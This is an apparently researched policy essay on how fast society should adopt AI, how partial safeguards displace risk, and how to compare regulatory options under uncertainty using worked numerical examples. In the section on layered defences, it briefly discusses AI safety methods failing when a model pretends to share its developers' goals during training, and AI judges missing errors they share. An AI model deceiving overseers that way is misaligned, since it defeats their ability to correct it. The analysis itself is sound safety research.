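They imagine an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which would be a disaster. Some sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it was clear that pupils were learning less. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

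Society learns about the danger by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. It learns at the same rate whether one sector has adopted the technology or all of them have. In a numerical example from Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 draft, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without one. It is therefore best for the sectors with the least potential for damage to adopt first, and for the others to follow as a disaster becomes less likely.

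In the same example, the damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the affected sectors cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, adoption across all sectors should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years.

Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Its potential for damage also grows faster, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. But this result depends on the assumption that the damage is large and grows with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that the numbers are hugely uncertain, so nobody should treat 40 or 60 years as a recommendation.

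Companies adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation might be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to use AI to spread it. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but a government would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and leave the rest alone. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind is always better than no regulation when companies ignore part of the damage. However, adoption in each sector is a separate decision in the model, so a harmful use cannot move from a sector with a ban to one without.

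### Learning from use

If harms appear only when people use AI, a government that delays adoption also delays the evidence of those harms. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) challenges the idea that society learns just by waiting. Gans calls that idea "lab learning" because it assumes that researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting the technology.

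His model has two periods, like the example above, and the more people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely any harm is to come to light. Suppose that AI brings benefits of 1 a year and, with probability p, also does damage of 2 a year. Without learning, society should adopt it if 2p is less than 1, which means p is below 0.5. Now suppose that full adoption in the first year reveals whether AI is harmful, and that society can drop it if it is. The first year is worth 1 − 2p on average. The second is worth 1 − p, because society continues only if AI is harmless. The total, 2 − 3p, is positive if p is below 0.67. A government that thinks AI is probably harmful should therefore sometimes adopt it to find out.

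Irreversibility makes this less attractive, because society cannot undo the damage from whatever it adopted in the first year. With the same numbers, the prospect of learning from use leads optimists to adopt less at first and moderate pessimists to adopt more. A government that puts p at 0.4 should begin with three quarters of full adoption, whereas it would adopt AI everywhere at once if it did not expect to learn. A government that puts p at 0.52 should begin with a little under half, rather than not adopting AI at all.

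The same problem affects safeguards. Suppose the government in the two-year example can repeal its safeguard freely, but the safeguard stops so much of the activity that nobody can tell how harmful it would have been. If the government acts, it learns nothing and keeps the safeguard for both years, which is worth 80q − 30. If it waits, it learns the truth, which is worth 25q. The threshold is 0.545, the same as if the government could not repeal the safeguard, because it never finds out whether it should.

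Gans thinks that learning in the lab works well for things like medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in use. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it. Displaced risk is also hard to study in advance, because it too depends on how people respond.

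If a government can limit the damage after a harm appears, for instance by improving computer security, it has less to gain from discovering the harm early. So when society can easily stop using AI, investing in resilience weakens Gans's argument for adopting it quickly to learn. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) compares ways of regulating two competing technologies when only use can show which is harmful. Making companies pay for harm afterwards usually works better than banning a technology in advance, because companies then consider the possible harm when they choose between technologies. But this works only if a court can identify the company responsible and the company can afford to pay, which is doubtful after a catastrophe or when the harm comes from an anonymous user of an open-weight model.

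### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both learning by doing and learning by waiting. Society learns by doing when a company develops or deploys a technology on a larger scale, and it learns by waiting when time reveals more about the technology at its present scale. Learning by doing is risky because the company cannot scale the technology back down, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. Discovering some side effects may require both, because they appear only after many people have used the technology for a long time.

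In the model, a single company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period. The technology is either good or bad for society, and its effect grows with its scale. The company has more reason to scale up than society does, because it bears less of the harm or receives more of the gains. It knows at least as much as the regulator and possibly much more. The regulator can tax the company, cap the technology or do both.

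An adaptive speed limit caps how far the company may have scaled up by each date, and the regulator adjusts the cap as information arrives. To set it, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows now. The company can stay below the cap without paying anything but can't exceed it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee. A policy's guarantee is how well society would fare if the company's private knowledge and preferences were whatever made that policy work worst. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, no policy can do better than the regulator controlling the technology directly, so no guarantee can be higher than that.

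The speed limit achieves this maximum. If the company scales up as fast as the limit allows, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If it goes slower, it has a reason, such as a bad result in its own tests or the hope of learning more before it commits. Since the company is more eager than society to scale up, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also strong enough for society.

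Other policies can offer the same guarantee, for example by adding certain payments below the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem is that, of these policies, only the adaptive speed limit is also time-consistent, provided the number of possible scales is finite. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where it could switch to another policy that is at least as good in every case and better in some. This matters because a company may ignore a policy that it expects the government to abandon, or change its behaviour to influence the next one. The speed limit changes as evidence arrives, but the regulator decides in advance how it will respond to that evidence, so it can adjust the limit without breaking a commitment.

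The theorems show what kind of policy to adopt but not how strict it should be. If the regulator thinks the technology is very likely to be good, the speed limit might hardly slow the company down. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limit, who should decide and how to enforce it. They think, with hindsight, that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

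A more serious limitation is that the model has only one company. If a regulator slows down a real company, its customers and engineers may move to a competitor or another country. The model cannot represent this, so its worst-case guarantee doesn't cover displaced risk. A speed limit that applies to only some developers might slow the careful ones while others catch up.

Going slowly may also give researchers time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if it does. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) focuses on this possibility and treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. In its basic model, a month's pause is worth more early than late, but this can reverse if safety research becomes more productive over time.

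### Why the models disagree

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend caution and Gans often recommends speed, mostly because they assume that evidence comes from different sources. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle this dispute, since the right speed limit depends on how much society learns from each source.

Environmental economists had the same argument in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that the case for some development is stronger if only development produces information. An oil company, for example, has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. But they thought this was unusual. Biologists can find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* later used the example of genetically modified organisms to show that the usual case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible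 step provides information.

Testing before release can reveal some AI harms much more easily than others. Before a model is released, testers can find out whether it gives instructions for making a poison. They are much less likely to discover how years of conversation with a chatbot affect lonely people. A government could reasonably delay one model until testers have checked it for poison instructions and let another reach the public so that researchers can study its social effects.

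Even when a harm can be discovered only through use, it matters how many people must use AI to reveal it. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering the harm rises in proportion to adoption. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that a little development might reveal nearly everything. If a release to 5% of users would reveal almost as much as a release to everyone, a small release is best even if Gans's main argument is right. But a small release may not reveal a harm that is very rare or depends on everyone using AI at once.

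Like Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans also treats the absence of bad news as good news. Casper and colleagues' argument about biased evidence is a reason to doubt this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is harmful, and everyone uses it for a year without any reported harm. In Gans's model, this proves the system is safe. But if there was only an even chance that any harm would have come to light, the probability that the system is harmful falls only to about 11% (0.1/0.9). A government that treats the lack of reported harm as proof of safety will relax its safeguards too soon.

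Governments also learn from each other. Gans notes that if one country adopts AI early, others can observe the results without adopting it themselves. Each therefore has a reason to let someone else go first, and all of them may learn too slowly. None of the three models can represent this, because each includes only one government.

All the calculations in this section also start from a probability that the risk is real. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee holds even if the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or wants, but it still requires the regulator to have some idea how likely the technology is to be dangerous. In every row of the table, an official who puts q at 0.1 and one who puts it at 0.6 will disagree about whether to act.

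## What happens to risk when a safeguard covers only part of the problem?

In the two-year example, the safeguard prevented harm worth 40 a year and caused none elsewhere. Few real safeguards are like this. Most apply to only some services, companies or countries, so the people they restrict can often go somewhere else.

### Offset, substitution, transfer and transformation

The standard classification of such side effects comes from Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a collection of American case studies on health and the environment. The book classifies a new harm by whether it is the same type as the harm the regulator wanted to reduce, and whether it falls on the same people. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

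| Category | Type of harm | People affected | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | An image service refuses to undress a photograph of a woman, and the user does it with an open-weight model instead. |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | A chatbot stops discussing suicide, so its users no longer read dangerous advice but no longer learn about a helpline either. |
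| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A filter catches fraudulent messages only in English, so fraudsters turn to victims who speak other languages. |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | A country makes adults prove their age in order to protect children from sexual images, and thieves steal the adults' identity documents. |

A regulator who counts only sexual images could notice an offset, but would miss the theft of identity documents. The classification also shows who bears the new harm, which matters even when the total falls. By 1997, passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 lives but killed 32 children, according to Jonathan Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment.) Saving about five people for every child killed is a net benefit, but few parents would have accepted it if a safer airbag was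 possible.

Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, classify side effects by their cause instead. Some are direct, as when workers removing asbestos from a school stir up fibres that would otherwise have stayed in the walls. Others depend on how people respond to a rule, which makes the link between the rule and the harm weaker and harder to prove. Most of the risk that AI safeguards displace depends on people's responses in this way.

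### How risk moves

Risk moves most simply when users switch to something the safeguard doesn't cover. The United States banned cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, because they might cause cancer. People still wanted something sweet, so they switched to saccharin, which researchers also came to suspect of causing cancer. Similarly, Swedes still needed electricity after Sweden closed a nuclear reactor at Barsebäck in 1999. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016) reports that renewable energy and energy saving replaced at most 1.5 of the 4 terawatt-hours lost. Most of the rest came from burning coal, largely in Denmark, and the emissions caused acid rain in Swedish forests.

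How many people switch to another tool depends on how much they want what was refused and how easily they can get it elsewhere. A person who asks an image generator for a nude of a classmate on a whim may give up after one refusal, but someone who sells such images will look for another tool and may need only a few minutes to find one.

Companies can also change how they build or use AI to fall outside a rule's definition. If a law applies to AI systems that decide who gets a job, an employer can use one system to sort the applications, another to rank them and a person to approve the top of the list. Together they reject the same applicants a single system would, although no part makes the decision by itself. A threshold for training computation has the same weakness, because a developer can keep a model just below it.

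Sometimes the activity stays where it is but effort shifts to whatever the regulator measures. A hosting site that must report how quickly it answers complaints may take staff off the team that looks for abusive images nobody has complained about and have them answer complaints instead. Its reported response times would improve, but victims who don't know about the images would be worse off.

Finally, people may take more risks because they feel protected. Rascoff and Revesz call this a "lulling effect" and seriously doubt the methods used to study it. With AI, the effect might occur if a platform labels the fake videos it detects and viewers conclude that every unlabeled video is real.

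Regulators often overlook these effects because the harm moves to an area that someone else is responsible for. Wiener compares this with hospitals. A large study in New York found that about 72% of injuries caused by hospital care were not due to a doctor's error. Other research traced many injuries to poor sharing of information, as when one specialist prescribes a drug without knowing about an allergy that another has recorded. Similarly, an agency that supervises hosting sites may never hear about images that people now exchange in private messages.

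Officials may also have little reason to check whether risk has moved elsewhere. A senior Swedish civil servant told Lofstedt that weighing one risk against another was logical, but that if the minister wanted a chemical phased out, the civil servant would get the bill passed whether or not it was completely sensible.

### Do AI rules usually displace harm?

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that risk-based AI rules, which put stricter duties on systems in higher risk categories, tend to move harm elsewhere instead of eliminating it. Paz thinks this is a predictable result of how such rules work, because companies adapt to the categories. The rules treat risk as a fixed property of a system, but risk also depends on how companies and users behave, and the rules change that behaviour.

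In his main example, a regulator tries to prevent discrimination in hiring, lending and public services by requiring bias audits and human oversight for high-risk systems. Companies respond by splitting their systems into components that each fall below the high-risk threshold. Auditors find nothing wrong with any component, because the discrimination comes from how the components work together. The human overseers see only the applicants that earlier components have let through. Smaller companies can't afford to comply and leave the market. The regulation appears to succeed because compliance is high and the documents are complete.

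This is a plausible account of how a rule could fail, but Paz doesn't measure any of it. He offers the hiring case as an illustration of a pattern that he says people have observed repeatedly. He gives no data from any real case, so we can't tell whether companies split 5% of their systems or most of them. He also leaves out companies that comply, or that stop using a discriminatory system because the audit would be embarrassing. He advises regulators to examine the whole decision process instead of each component, and to track outcomes as well as compliance. This advice is sound even if displacement turns out to be rare.

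Environmental researchers have argued for longer about how common such effects are. Whipple warned in *Redistributing Risk* (1985) that regulation can merely move risk around, but conceded that many safety measures, if not most, cause no obvious shift. Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner reviewed many alleged examples in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (2008) and concluded that only a few were genuine. Graham and Wiener replied that the reviewers had chosen their cases badly and wrongly dismissed several of them.

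Rascoff and Revesz object that people who look for harmful side effects tend to ignore beneficial ones. For example, stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Lofstedt and Schlag admit that researchers have concentrated on harmful side effects, but think this is justified because regulators play them down. This focus might correct the balance in a public debate, but an evaluator measuring a safeguard's net effect has to count both kinds. Wiener himself thinks risk regulation has almost certainly done more good than harm.

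### Calculating the net effect

Suppose an activity causes total harm H, and each act does the same amount of harm. A safeguard with coverage c and strength s stops a share c × s of the activity, which prevents harm of H × c × s where the safeguard applies. Now suppose that a share d of the stopped activity moves elsewhere, and that each act there does k times as much harm as before. This adds harm of H × c × s × d × k. Subtracting it gives:

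net harm prevented = H × c × s × (1 − dk)

Any benefit that spreads beyond the target has to be added separately.

The government that wants to reduce sexual images made with AI could use this formula to compare its two rules. Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline harm is 100 units. The strict rule for the largest hosting sites covers 60% of the activity and stops 90% of that, so it prevents 54 units of harm before accounting for displacement. The weaker rule for nearly all hosts and toolmakers covers 95% of the activity and stops half of that, so it prevents 47.5 units.

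If no uploads move elsewhere under the weaker rule, it is better than the strict rule when the strict rule's dk is above about 0.12, because 54 × (1 − dk) is then less than 47.5. This would happen if slightly more than 12% of the uploads the strict rule stopped moved to sites where they did equal harm, or if slightly more than 24% moved to sites where they did half as much.

| Share that moves (d) | Relative harm (k) | dk | Net harm prevented by the strict rule |
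|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −10.8 |

In the bottom row, the strict rule raises total harm from 100 to 110.8. Whether a safeguard does more harm than good depends only on whether dk is above 1. If it is, extending the safeguard or making it stricter without changing d or k increases total harm.

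The value of k is hard to guess. An image on a small site may reach fewer people, which would put k below 1, but it may also stay up for years if the site ignores complaints, which would put k above 1. A government can be unsure about k even after the activity has moved. In 2013, the European Union suspended several uses of three pesticides to protect bees, and farmers turned to older ones, which they sprayed several times. Lofstedt and Schlag believe the older pesticides may be worse for bees, but they acknowledged in 2016 that nobody knew whether the suspension had reduced the risk.

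It is also unrealistic to assume that nothing escapes the weaker rule. If dk for that rule is 0.1, it prevents 42.75 instead of 47.5. The strict rule is then better if its own dk is below about 0.21. A broad rule should usually have a lower d, but its k could be higher because the few places it leaves open may be the worst ones.

### The theorem of the second best

If a government can't make every host follow the ideal rule, applying it to the hosts it can reach doesn't necessarily improve matters. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when something prevents one of the conditions for the best outcome from being met, meeting one of the others may not help. Whether it does depends on how the parts of the system affect each other.

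Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives an example with three equally important goods, X, Y and Z. Ideally, the government would tax none of them. But if there is a 10% tax on Y that it can't remove, people buy too little Y and too much X and Z. A small tax on Z then helps by pushing some spending back towards Y. The best tax on Z is 4.6%, and removing any tax on Z of up to 9.6% leaves people worse off. If the tax on Y is 100%, the same is true of removing any tax on Z of up to 61%.

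Similarly, when a safeguard has limited coverage, a milder version can prevent more harm than a stricter one. Suppose that stopping 90% of abusive uploads to the largest sites would be best if every other host did the same. But the other hosts do nothing, so determined uploaders move to them and dk is 0.5. The rule then prevents 100 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 27. A milder rule stops only 60% of abusive uploads to the same sites, mainly those by casual users who give up when blocked, so dk is only 0.1. It prevents 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 32.4. In this case, the government should ask less of the large sites until it can reach the others.

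The theorem does not imply that partial safeguards usually fail. If dk were 0.1 at both levels of strictness, the strict version would prevent 48.6 and would clearly be better. The theorem doesn't favour doing nothing either. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had argued that a government should apply the ideal rule if it doesn't know which way to depart from it. Lipsey replies that Ng's assumptions favour keeping the status quo, and that under more realistic assumptions there is no general presumption for any policy, including keeping the status quo.

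In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Schwarz questions the popular claim that Lipsey and Lancaster proved we should not get as close to an ideal as we can. Meeting more of the conditions for an ideal does not always bring us closer to it. A government that has banned abusive images on nine sites out of ten has met most of the conditions, but it is no closer to protecting anyone if all the images have moved to the tenth.

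The main consequence of the theorem for someone choosing a safeguard is that they need to estimate d and k, rather than assume that some protection is better than none or that a partial rule is pointless.

### Broad coverage and layered defences

Defence in depth, which people sometimes confuse with broad coverage, means protecting the same activity with several safeguards in case one fails. Bengio and colleagues compare it to preventing infections with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is completely effective. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and suspend users who keep trying. These three safeguards protect one service but do nothing about other services.

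Layers can make a safeguard much stronger. If they fail independently, the probability that an attack gets past all of them is the product of the probabilities that each one misses it (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). In an example from Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, the probability would still be 10%, and a single layer that fails 1% of the time would be safer than all ten.

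Most real layers of safeguards share some of their failures. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and half of the requests each one misses are written in a way neither can recognise. Then at least 5% of dangerous requests get past both. Adding eight more filters with the same blind spot will not bring this below 5%.

Dung and Mai examined whether seven AI safety methods would fail under the same seven conditions, such as a model pretending to share its developers' goals during training. The cheapest methods shared almost all their weaknesses. These included training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another AI system's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three adjust a model after the same kind of initial training and work best when judging an answer is easier than producing it. Methods with different weaknesses tended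 to cost more or make the systems less capable. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, so it shows which combinations deserve testing but not how often they would fail.

Two studies provide more direct evidence that AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing would have led them to do so a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made forecasts on 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to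 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

Neither study tested safety filters, so we can't use their figures to estimate how many attacks would get past two filters. But the figures are a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of two AI-based filters as if the filters failed independently. They are also a reason to be cautious about using one AI system to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same danger in software. If similar models write, defend and test a program, the tester may overlook the flaws that the writer introduced.

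Even perfect layers can't make up for limited coverage. If the largest hosting sites added enough layers to stop every abusive upload, the strict rule would prevent 60 instead of 54, before accounting for displacement. Extending the original rule to every host would prevent 90.

Some layers of protection also cover AI models that the developers' own safeguards never reach. Bengio and colleagues mention controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. A supplier who checks who is buying these materials can stop an attacker regardless of which model the attacker used.

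### The case against covering everything

Extending a strong safeguard to the whole activity looks best in the formula because the formula omits cost. A consent-checking system may be a minor expense for a site with a hundred million users but unaffordable for a forum run by volunteers. If small hosts close, their lawful users lose the service too, and a few large companies gain more of the market.

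Broad rules are also harder to enforce. A regulator can visit the twenty largest hosts every year but not thousands of small ones, many of them abroad. If hosts responsible for 30% of the activity covered by the weaker rule ignore it, the rule prevents about 33 instead of 47.5, and the strict rule is better until its dk reaches about 0.38. The government might still believe it has covered 95% of the problem, because the law applies to that share.

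Another objection is that wide prevention exposes more people to side effects. Wiener's examples are vaccination programmes, which make a few healthy people ill, and precautionary antibiotics, which encourage resistant bacteria. Similarly, AI safeguards obstruct harmless uses as a side effect.

This burden can grow quickly when a rule extends to sites where abuse is rare. Suppose that 1% of the images uploaded to the largest sites are abusive, compared with 0.1% elsewhere, and that an automated check catches 90% of abusive images but also blocks 2% of lawful ones. For every 100,000 uploads to the largest sites, it blocks 900 abusive images and 1,980 lawful ones, or about two lawful images for each abusive one. For every 100,000 uploads elsewhere, it blocks 90 abusive images and 1,998 lawful ones, or about 22 for each. Many people would accept the higher ratio if a moderator restored lawful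 images within an hour, but not if the uploaders lost their accounts.

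## How can options be compared when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

The government that wants to reduce sexual images made with AI would choose differently depending on how much harm the images do and how much of that harm would move elsewhere. Even if its advisers can't agree on how likely each possibility is, they can work out how each option would turn out in each case, then compare the options across all the cases. Different ways of making this comparison can lead to different choices.

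This kind of disagreement is common with AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk. Forecasts also depend on the question asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

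### A table of losses

Suppose the advisers agree on three possible futures. If the government does nothing, the images do 10 units of harm in the mild future and 100 in each of the two severe ones. In one severe future, no harm moves elsewhere. In the other, many uploaders move to worse sites, so dk (the share of the stopped activity that moves, multiplied by its relative harm there) is 1.2 for the strict rule and 0.2 for the weaker one.

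As before, the strict rule stops 54% of the activity and the weaker rule stops 47.5%. The strict rule costs 8, while the weaker rule costs 15 because it burdens many more hosts. An option's loss is the remaining harm plus its cost. For example, if displacement is high under the strict rule, harm rises from 100 to 110.8, so the loss is 118.8.

| Option | Mild | Severe, no displacement | Severe, high displacement | Worst loss |
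|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Strict rule | 12.6 | 54 | 118.8 | 118.8 |
| Weaker rule | 20.25 | 67.5 | 77 | 77 |

Each option is the best one in exactly one future. (The table treats waiting as doing nothing, so it leaves out the value of anything the government might learn.)

### Expected loss

The usual approach is to calculate each option's expected loss by multiplying its loss in each future by the probability of that future and adding up the results. If all three futures are equally likely, the expected loss is 70 for waiting, 61.8 for the strict rule and 54.9 for the weaker rule, so the government should choose the weaker rule.

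Advisers who can't agree on probabilities can work out which probabilities would change the choice. Suppose the two severe futures are equally likely. The weaker rule then has the lowest expected loss if the probability of the mild future is below about 65%. The strict rule is best between about 65% and 84%, because it costs little more than half as much as the weaker rule, and waiting is best above that. An adviser who puts the mild future at 20% and one who puts it at 60% disagree about the risk, but both should choose the weaker rule. One who puts it at 75% should choose the strict rule.

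These thresholds change if one severe future is more likely than the other. If the mild future has a 50% chance, the weaker rule is better than the strict one only when a severe future has at least a 38% chance of bringing high displacement.

### The worst loss and the greatest regret

A government can avoid using probabilities by choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this criterion, which decision theorists call minimax. It favours the weaker rule, whose worst loss is 77.

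Minimising the worst loss can let one terrible future determine the choice, even if the choice hardly matters in that future. Suppose the advisers add a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm and that neither rule can prevent. The losses in that disaster would be 1,000 for waiting, 1,008 for the strict rule and 1,015 for the weaker one. A government that minimises its worst loss would now wait, which reduces its loss in the disaster by at most 15 units but risks much larger losses in the severe futures.

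In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed comparing options by regret instead. An option's regret in a given future is the difference between its loss and the loss from the best option for that future. The government finds each option's greatest regret across the possible futures and chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

| Option | Mild | Severe, no displacement | Severe, high displacement | Greatest regret |
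|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 46 | 23 | 46 |
| Strict rule | 2.6 | 0 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| Weaker rule | 10.25 | 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 |

The weaker rule wins easily because it is never far behind the best option, even though it is the best in only one future. Adding the unpreventable disaster makes little difference, because the weaker rule's regret in that future is only 15.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives an example. British planners don't know whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. If homes do switch, someone will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure, whichever power stations the planners have built. That cost could still determine which power stations the planners choose if they minimise the worst-case cost, but it cancels out when they calculate regret.

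Anderson and Zachary also tried both criteria on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 for a planner who minimised the worst cost and 0.329 for one who minimised the greatest regret. This small advantage suggests that minimising regret is a less wasteful way to be cautious.

Climate researchers recently used regret on a much larger scale in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026). They assembled 100 versions of a model of the climate and the economy from the published literature, worked out the best policy for each version, tested the policies in all 100, and ranked them by greatest regret. They averaged over uncertain numbers within each version and used regret only across versions, where they saw no strong consensus on the probabilities. They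 found that robustness favoured faster cuts in emissions.

### Good enough in enough futures

Some governments would settle for an acceptable result, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". To keep the loss to 80 or less in all three futures, the government has to choose the weaker rule. No option keeps the loss to 60 or less in all three, but the strict rule does so in two futures and each of the others in only one.

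A government can compare options using info-gap decision theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim set out in a 2006 book. The government starts with its best estimates and the highest loss it would accept. For each option, it calculates how far the estimates could be off before the loss might exceed that limit. It then chooses the option that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the best estimates are a baseline harm of 60 and a dk of 0.3 for the strict rule and 0.1 for the weaker one. If these are right, the losses are 60 for waiting, 45.3 for the strict rule and 49.4 for the weaker rule. Now suppose the true harm and both values of dk are all higher than estimated by the same unknown percentage. If the government will accept a loss of up to 80, waiting is acceptable until the true values are 33% above the estimates, the strict rule until they are 65% above, and the weaker rule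 until they are 78% above. The government should therefore choose the weaker rule, because it remains acceptable under the largest error in the estimates.

If the government will accept only 55, the strict rule still meets that requirement when the estimates are off by up to 20%, and the weaker rule does when they are off by up to 15%. Waiting fails even if the estimates are correct. A more demanding government should therefore choose the strict rule.

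This is useful when people have an estimate but don't know how much to trust it. It is less useful under deep uncertainty, when they may have no estimate worth starting from. An option that survives an error of 78% could still fail badly if the true harm is ten times the estimate.

### Robust Decision Making

Three futures are too few for a real decision, and the advisers may have left out the ones that matter most. In Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND, analysts use a computer to test options in hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for the conditions under which an option fails and use what they find to improve it.

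The analysts first work with the people involved in the decision to fill in a grid with four parts:

- **Uncertainties** are things the government can't control, such as how much harm the images do and how many uploaders would move.
- **Levers** are things it can control, such as which hosts a rule covers and how strict it is.
- **Relationships** connect the two to the results. In this case, they are the net-effect formula and the costs of each rule.
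- **Metrics** are the results people care about, such as harm to victims, lawful images wrongly removed and costs to hosts.

People who disagree about an uncertain quantity don't have to settle on one number, because analysts include the whole range of values that anyone finds plausible. If people disagree about how the factors affect each other, analysts can run more than one model. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, thinks methods like this could help experts, officials and the public talk to each other again.

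Next, the analysts calculate how every option performs in every future. In a version small enough to calculate by hand, the baseline harm is 10, 40, 70 or 100, and dk for the strict rule is 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 or 1.2. The weaker rule's dk is always a sixth as large. These values make 20 futures, including the three in the table.

The analysts then have to decide what counts as failure. Suppose an option fails if its regret is above 15. Waiting fails in seven of the 20 futures, the strict rule in four and the weaker rule in none.

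Analysts use scenario discovery to find what an option's failures have in common. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) gives the example of a city that cuts the price of public transport to make travel easier. Analysts would look for the combinations of conditions in which the lower price doesn't make travel easier. In the small example, the strict rule fails whenever the baseline harm is at least 70 and dk is at least 0.9, and never otherwise. In a real study, a computer searches thousands of futures for such a description. The description should include most of the failures and few of the successes, and be simple enough for a minister to understand.

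This gives the advisers something more specific to argue about. Someone who supports the strict rule needs a reason to think that the harm is below 70 or that dk will stay below 0.9, but doesn't need to show that AI is dangerous in general. The government also knows that a study of where uploaders would go is more useful than another poll on whether people disapprove of the images.

The result depends on the definition of failure. If failure means regret above 10, the strict rule fails in six futures, the weaker rule in seven and waiting in 11. The strict rule now looks slightly better than the weaker one, although its worst failures are much larger.

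Finally, the analysts revise the options and test them again. Five of the weaker rule's seven failures occur when the baseline harm is only 10, because the rule then costs more than the harm it prevents. The government could exempt the smallest hosts. Suppose this reduces coverage from 95% to 85% and the cost from 15 to 8, but raises dk from a sixth to a quarter of the strict rule's. The revised rule has a regret above 10 in only one of the 20 futures, and its greatest regret is 11.5. It is a better compromise than any of the original options, and the advisers found it without agreeing on any probabilities. They could also plan in advance how to change course in the futures where a rule fails, an approach known as adaptive pathways.

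The analysts can't decide how much each metric should matter. The loss table treats one unit of harm to victims and one unit of cost to hosts as equally bad. If costs counted three times as much, the greatest regret would be 30 for waiting, 34.8 for the strict rule and 40.25 for the weaker rule, so someone who weighted them that way would wait.

*Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty* (Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel, 2026) separates disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. In the climate model it uses, people's ethical views could affect the recommended policy more than uncertainty about population and the economy did.

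### What researchers have done for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full Robust Decision Making study of an AI safeguard, though people have proposed doing one. At least one study uses regret to choose an AI policy and reports numbers.

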